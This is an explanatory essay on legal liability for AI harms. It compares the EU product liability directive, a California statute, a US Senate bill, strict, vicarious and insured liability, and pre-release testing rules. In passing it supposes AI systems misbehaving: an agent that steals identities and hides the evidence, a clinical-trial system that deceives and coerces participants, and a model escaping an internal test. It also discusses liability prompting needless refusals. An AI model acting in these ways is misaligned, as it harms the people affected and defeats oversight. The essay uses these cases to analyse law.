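A state can pressure a developer to settle only if it has a legal claim to threaten, and American defect law often does not provide one. A court may hold that a chatbot is not a product, or a claimant may be unable to show what was wrong with it. Product liability does not cover a model that its developer never sold, and a developer that causes a catastrophe may be unable to pay for the damage. Lawmakers and scholars have proposed several other rules, each of which closes only some of these gaps.

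### Europe's new product law

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces a product liability law from 1985. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed that date from 9 December. The directive defines software as a product, which settles for the EU the question that has divided American judges.

The directive has a single test of defect instead of the three American categories. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The patient who took the wrong dose would not have to choose among manufacturing, design and warning defects. The court would consider all the circumstances, including the chatbot's labelling, its reasonably foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release. Asking a chatbot about drugs is a foreseeable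 use. The developer could not use its terms of service to exclude liability to her.

She would still have to prove the defect, her injury and the link between them, but the directive makes this easier. Once her claim looks plausible, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the developer doesn't. The court also presumes a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the injury during foreseeable use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The developer can try to rebut each presumption.

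The last presumption suits cases where even an expert with a full copy of the weights cannot explain a particular wrong answer. How much it helps may depend on the country, because Irish claimants only ever have to show that their case is more likely than not, whereas a German judge normally has to be convinced.

Under European law, a maker can usually escape liability by proving that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence fails if the defect came from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the maker still controlled the product. Control includes the ability to supply updates, so a chatbot that runs on its developer's own computers stays under the developer's control for as long as it is available. Lawyers in California may have to argue about which version of a chatbot counts as the one "manufactured", but there should be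 less dispute about this in Europe.

Victims of misuse can also recover more from a developer under the directive than in many American states. If a defective chatbot helps a man lock a clinic's computers and a patient is injured as a result, she could recover all her damages from the developer, even though the attacker contributed to the harm. A jury in some American states could make the developer pay only 10%. The patient would first have to show that the chatbot was defective. "Reasonably foreseeable use" does not distinguish between malicious and innocent users, so whether the chatbot was defective would probably depend on whether the developer should have expected the attack and guarded against it.

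The directive can cover developers that keep their models in-house. Its definition of "manufacturer" includes a company that develops a product for its own use, and a product enters service when someone first uses it commercially in the EU, even if it was never on the market. On a plain reading, a developer that used an unreleased model commercially in its Paris office could be liable if the model escaped and injured someone. If the office were in San Francisco, neither American product liability law nor the directive would cover the model. Neither would cover a model stolen before it was sold or put into service. The directive also excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

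Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used purely for work, and loss of data not used for work at all. A user whom a chatbot drove into psychosis could therefore claim, but Hugging Face and the warehouse that lost $200,000 in sales could not.

Developers also have a defence if they can prove that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under their control. This defence could matter a great deal for misalignment that no existing test would reveal. Countries may depart from it, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence while Germany keeps it. Whether the victim of an undetectable flaw wins might therefore depend on the country.

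National governments must turn the directive into law by 9 December 2026. Until a country does so, an injured person there generally cannot rely on the directive against a private company. In August, Reed Smith reported that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Another 12 countries had draft laws, seven had taken first steps, and five, including Spain and Greece, had made no publicly known progress.

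A second European proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue over negligence rather than a defect. The EU abandoned it in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note. People harmed because model weights were badly guarded probably have no product claim, so without the directive they must rely on their own country's negligence law.

### A defence that California forbids, and a bill in Congress

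California's Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, bars the companies in the insulin case from blaming the agent's autonomy. It is much narrower than the directive, and the patient must still prove carelessness or a defect. It adds nothing in the cyberattack case because the developer there blames a person.

California's law may not change many outcomes. Ramakrishnan looked for cases in which a developer had argued in its defence that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. He found none, because developers argue instead that they took reasonable precautions. The defence he looked for is not quite the one California forbids, but it is close enough to suggest that the law mainly rules out a defence developers were not relying on.

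The AI LEAD Act, a US Senate bill from 2025, would go further by creating a federal right to sue AI developers on product liability principles. A patient in Ohio or Tennessee could sue under federal law even though her state defines products as tangible things. The bill was still a proposal when Ramakrishnan described it in 2026. It will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in January 2027, though a member of the next Congress could reintroduce it. It would do little for people injured by stolen weights or by a model that its developer used only internally, unless the final text dropped the usual limits of product liability.

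### Dynamite, tigers and frontier models

People who carry out what the law calls an abnormally dangerous activity are liable for the harm it causes, even if they took every reasonable care to prevent it. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* gives blasting with dynamite and keeping a pet tiger as examples. Under the American Law Institute's third Restatement, an activity qualifies if it is not in common usage and creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone involved is careful.

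Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon, because it takes so much computing power. He expects more dispute about whether it is dangerous enough. Ramakrishnan sees two further obstacles. Courts have generally applied the rule to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, which is why it does not cover gun shops. And as more developers build models with dangerous abilities, it will get harder to call the activity uncommon. These obstacles only constrain judges, since a legislature could declare that the rule applies.

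If a strict liability rule covered stolen models, the biggest change would be for people harmed by their use. In the hospital attack, negligence law would probably reach only the developer that had ignored a written warning. The strict rule would also reach the developer whose strong controls had failed in a way no expert foresaw. Because the rule does not depend on a sale, it could also cover a dangerous agent that escapes from an internal test.

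Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would not help the patient who took the wrong dose, because answering questions about medicines is not abnormally dangerous. It probably would not help the man's brother either. A rule aimed at catastrophe would therefore not affect most current chatbot lawsuits, and courts would still need negligence or product liability to decide them.

Weil's main argument in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) is that strict liability would improve developers' incentives. Developers impose risks on other people without paying for them, as a factory does when it pollutes a river, and strict liability would make them pay. It would also spare courts from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. Finally, it would reward developers for inventing new precautions, whereas negligence law, he argues, requires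 only well-established ones.

Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, adds that courts ask narrow questions about carelessness. If an SUV hits a pedestrian, they ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether a lighter car would have been enough. He expects courts to ask whether an AI developer used standard safety techniques, but not whether it should have built such a model at all.

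Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover that decision. He quotes a judge in a 1951 English case who thought that if cricket could not be played on a ground without substantial risk, nobody should play there. He also cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use.

The Pennsylvania case helps a claimant less than it seems to, because hardly any chatbot is too harmful for *anyone* to use. A developer whose model helps millions of people and badly injures a few could easily pass that test. Ramakrishnan more plausibly predicts that a jury would have little sympathy for a developer that released a model despite a serious risk it did not know how to reduce. No jury has yet decided such a case, so both predictions remain largely untested.

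Ramakrishnan and Weil also disagree about causation. Suppose a developer skipped a round of testing and its model later injured someone. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's concern that the claimant may be unable to show what the tests would have found, because nobody can trace the fault through the model. Ramakrishnan answers that courts relax the standard of proof when the carelessness is clear. In 1962 a federal appeals court considered the case of a sailor who fell overboard. He had last been seen more than five hours before anyone noticed he was missing, and the captain chose not to search. The court ordered the shipowner to pay full damages, even though nobody could prove that a search would have saved him. That reasoning would help a claimant less if it was unclear whether the developer had been careless.

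### When strangers get the benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models do, although they receive only part of the benefit. In an invented example, security researchers ask a model to write code that demonstrates flaws in free software, so that volunteers can repair it. Each request earns the developer $1 and saves the software's users $1,000 on average. One request in a million comes from a criminal, who uses the code to do $20 million of damage, so the average harm is $20 per request.

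Answering each of these requests benefits society by $1,001 and costs it $20. But a developer that had to pay for all the damage would lose $19 on each request, so it would train its model to refuse. Under a negligence rule, it could keep answering as long as it took reasonable steps to spot the criminals.

Weil proposes subsidising the benefits directly, with grants, tax credits or prizes, while still making developers pay for the harm. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model does. Even if the government gave the developer $1 billion a year, refusing a request would still save it $19. The payment would have to depend on answering that kind of request, and he doubts that any legislature could design such a scheme for a technology with so many uses.

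He applies the same reasoning to drug doses. If a developer had to pay whenever a user harmed himself with dosing information, its model would probably refuse far too many questions about safe doses. This example is a little weaker because most of the people who benefit are the developer's own customers, who can pay for a more helpful chatbot. But customers on a flat monthly fee don't pay extra for a useful answer, so the developer gains little from each useful answer it gives.

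If the developer does not pay the $20 million, the criminal's victim bears the loss, unless the criminal has money. The victim is then financing a benefit to everyone else. Weil thinks this matters most for people who never dealt with the developer, since an unhappy customer can at least switch to a competitor. Ramakrishnan accepts that there is a case for a public fund to compensate people injured by AI, but sees no reason to make them win a lawsuit first.

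The two are closer on egregious behaviour, such as a chatbot encouraging a plainly false delusion. Ramakrishnan is open to strict product liability for such behaviour, because conduct that bad is usually a sign of carelessness anyway. He proposed his own malfunction rule partly to get a similar result within negligence.

### Treating the model like an employee

An employer has to pay for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Several scholars would extend this rule, called vicarious liability, to AI. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post prompted by the Hugging Face attack, proposes treating whatever a model does as the act of the company running it, in both criminal and civil law. One commenter accepted that he should pay the medical bills if his dog bit someone, but thought it "deranged" to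 treat him as if he had bitten the person himself.

A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design takes a more limited approach. He imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent steals people's identities and hides the evidence. The user did nothing wrong, and the victims may be unable to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Under the bill, the developer would be liable if the victims showed that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

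Some torts depend on what the wrongdoer knew or intended. For these, the bill presumes that the model had whatever state of mind a court would infer from the same conduct in a person, unless the developer shows otherwise. In the insulin case, the warehouse could probably recover from the developer without proving carelessness, because a person who broke into its stock system and took it offline would have committed a tort. The bill would not help the clinic's patient, because the attacker intended the harm.

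This is the only alternative that bases a claim on something like the safety field's idea of misalignment, because it asks whether the *model* behaved wrongly. Ramakrishnan thinks that is also its main weakness. He describes a chatbot that tells a user a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat. If the chatbot made the answer up, it might count as negligent, like a professional who invents advice. If it found the answer in a faulty database the developer had given it, it may have behaved reasonably. The developer would then have no tort by the model to answer for, despite having carelessly chosen the database.

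The rule could also distort a developer's choice of precautions. Suppose the developer could either train a model to refuse suspicious requests or check users' identities before giving them access to its dangerous abilities. The identity checks might work better, but if liability depends on how the model behaves, the developer has a reason to prefer the training.

Ordinary vicarious liability is narrower than the Rhode Island bill. An employer is not responsible for something an employee does entirely on his own account. Ramakrishnan's example is an agent that is supposed to buy party supplies but defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation. The agent that broke into the warehouse, by contrast, was trying to answer the delivery firm's question. A developer also does not employ a model that someone else has downloaded and runs at home. Used alone, the rule would therefore miss most harm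 from published weights, and every case in which the developer was careless but the model was not.

### When the harm is more than the company is worth

All of these rules assume that somebody can pay. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe costing $200 billion if it takes no precautions. He lists three sets of precautions, and the other figures in the table are calculated from his numbers. Under strict liability the developer can lose at most its $5 billion, so it has reason to count only that much of the harm.

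| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Chance of catastrophe | Developer's total expected cost | Society's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

Society would be best off with the comprehensive precautions, but strict liability leads the developer to choose the basic ones. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule works better because a careful developer can avoid liability entirely. If courts cleared any developer that took the advanced precautions, those precautions would cost the developer a total of $50 million, less than the $60 million for the basic ones.

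But his own figures also show where negligence stops working. If courts insisted on the comprehensive precautions, the developer would have to spend $200 million to be safe from liability. It would do better to take the basic precautions and risk bankruptcy. In fact, no threat of damages after a catastrophe could make it spend more than $100 million, because that is all it expects to lose by doing nothing. (A real company may also care about its reputation, or about not killing people.)

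Vicarious liability and the EU directive have the same problem as strict liability, because a careful developer may still have to pay. California's ban on the autonomy defence does not affect that problem. A developer could make matters worse by moving its riskiest model into a subsidiary with few assets, a worry that commenters raised about the no-fault liability proposal.

The first of Weil's two remedies is compulsory insurance, with more cover required for more dangerous models. An insurer that had to pay the full $200 billion would charge at least $2 billion if the developer took only basic precautions and perhaps a tenth of that if it took comprehensive ones, which would give the developer good reason to take comprehensive precautions. This works only if insurers can measure the risk and pay the claim. If no insurer would sell a policy, the developer could not release the model unless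 its investors put up enough money for it to self-insure.

The second remedy is to charge developers for catastrophes that nearly happened. Weil imagines an AI system running a clinical trial that deceives and coerces people into taking part. The drug harms 100 of them, and each suffers $100,000 in harm. A jury finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm from that risk was $2 billion (0.002 × $1 trillion). Split among the 100 people, that would give each of them $20 million in punitive damages (damages meant to punish or deter), on top of compensation for the $100,000 harm.

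Such an award would be hard to win under current law. Punitive damages usually require malice or recklessness, and courts are wary of awards many times larger than the actual loss. This one would be 200 times larger. The calculation also assumes that a smaller disaster always comes first. If that happened with only one such release in ten, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for a risk worth $2 billion. To correct for this, a jury would have to award $20 billion, which might bankrupt the developer and bring back the original problem.

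Weil also acknowledges that developers might learn to prevent the small disasters without making the large ones less likely. He would therefore allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. A developer could not avoid these damages just by teaching its system not to lie in clinical trials, but a jury would need a good deal of expert help to distinguish such a narrow fix from one that also reduces the large risk.

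Kierans and colleagues prefer to borrow from nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps American nuclear operators' liability for an accident at the most insurance the industry can get, and victims are paid quickly. Kierans and colleagues think a similar cap could persuade AI developers to accept strict safety standards in return. Weil objects that engineers know how to make a nuclear plant safe, but nobody knows how to make an AI system of unlimited ability safe. He wants developers to keep worrying about the worst case, and a cap would let them stop.

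The EU directive lets governments use compensation schemes, preferably not publicly funded, when the liable company is insolvent. Such a scheme would help victims, but it would not make developers more careful unless their contributions rose with the risk.

### A reason not to look

Liability can also discourage a developer from finding out what its model might do. A test that reveals a danger may help a claimant prove what caused her injury. It also shows that the developer knew about the danger, which can lead to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan thinks the problem is worse in AI than in other industries, because regulators often require makers of drugs, cars and chemicals to test their products, while AI developers face much less pressure to test. AI developers are also best placed to discover the risks.

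Kierans and colleagues argue almost the opposite, that thorough safety records reduce a developer's liability. They cite research on nuclear security in which judges, lawyers and insurers said that good documentation helps. Both arguments can be right, because records help a developer that fixes the problems it finds but hurt one that releases the model anyway. Before testing, a developer may not know which it will be. The nuclear evidence also comes from an industry where regulators already require extensive testing.

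Commenters on *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* suggested that a no-fault rule would solve the problem. If a developer has to pay whether or not it knew of a risk, it gains nothing by staying ignorant, and knowing might help it avoid the harm. Ramakrishnan thinks this would be a partial solution at best. The claimant would still have to prove that the model caused her injury, so evidence of causation could still hurt the developer. Proof that the developer knew of the risk would also still increase the damages, unless legislators abolished punitive awards.

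Weil's punitive damages could make this worse. The jury in his clinical trial example needs an estimate of the chance of catastrophe, and the obvious source would be the developer's own risk assessment. A developer that had written down "0.2%" would have supplied the figure behind a $2 billion award, while claimants suing a developer that had never made an estimate would have to argue from outside experts' guesses.

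Disclosure rules in court do not fully solve this either, because the EU directive penalises a developer that withholds evidence it has, but not one that never ran the test. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators could impose extra damages on developers that failed to investigate a risk or did not hire independent experts to look for it. After a catastrophe, directors who had refused to hire such experts could be personally liable, which would give them something to lose even if the company was already ruined.

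### Rules before release

Ramakrishnan doubts that even these changes would be enough. He wants a law that requires developers to investigate their models' risks, with government officials or independent experts checking that they do it properly. In 2024 he argued that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed rules might be premature, but he has changed his mind because highly dangerous abilities are now emerging.

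A rule of this kind avoids both of the problems that liability creates. A developer that must run a test cannot protect itself by skipping it. A regulator can also require the comprehensive precautions in the table whatever the developer is worth, because it does not have to collect $200 billion after a catastrophe. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer already expecting to lose a ruinous lawsuit might gamble on releasing a dangerous model, and a regulator can act before that happens.

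Weil objects that regulators know less about advanced AI than the companies they would regulate. Some of their rules would be too strict and others too lax, and a company that had complied would have no reason to do more. He also points out that people disagree deeply about how dangerous AI is. A legislature has to settle that disagreement before it can write strict rules, whereas a court can wait until an injury occurs.

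These objections are stronger against rules about how to build a safe model than against rules about testing and disclosure. A regulator can require a developer to test whether a model can plan a cyberattack, and to report the result, without already knowing the answer. But such rules do not replace liability. A developer could comply with every reporting requirement and still injure a patient with a wrong dose, and the patient would still need to be able to sue for compensation.

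Weil accepts that liability is sometimes not enough. Developers may be unable to protect their weights from a foreign government, however much they would have to pay for a theft, so he sees a role for security rules and government support. *The limits of liability* (Weil, 2024) adds that liability alone is a poor way to produce public goods, such as safety research that every developer could use.

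Weil also gives an example of harm from competition that none of these liability rules would cover. In it, Meta publishes a model's weights, and Chinese developers learn enough from them to start catching up. Under that pressure, OpenAI takes less care and releases a system that hurts someone. The victim might have a claim against OpenAI, but Weil thinks it implausible that a court would hold Meta liable. He suggests that some direct regulation of published weights may be needed instead.
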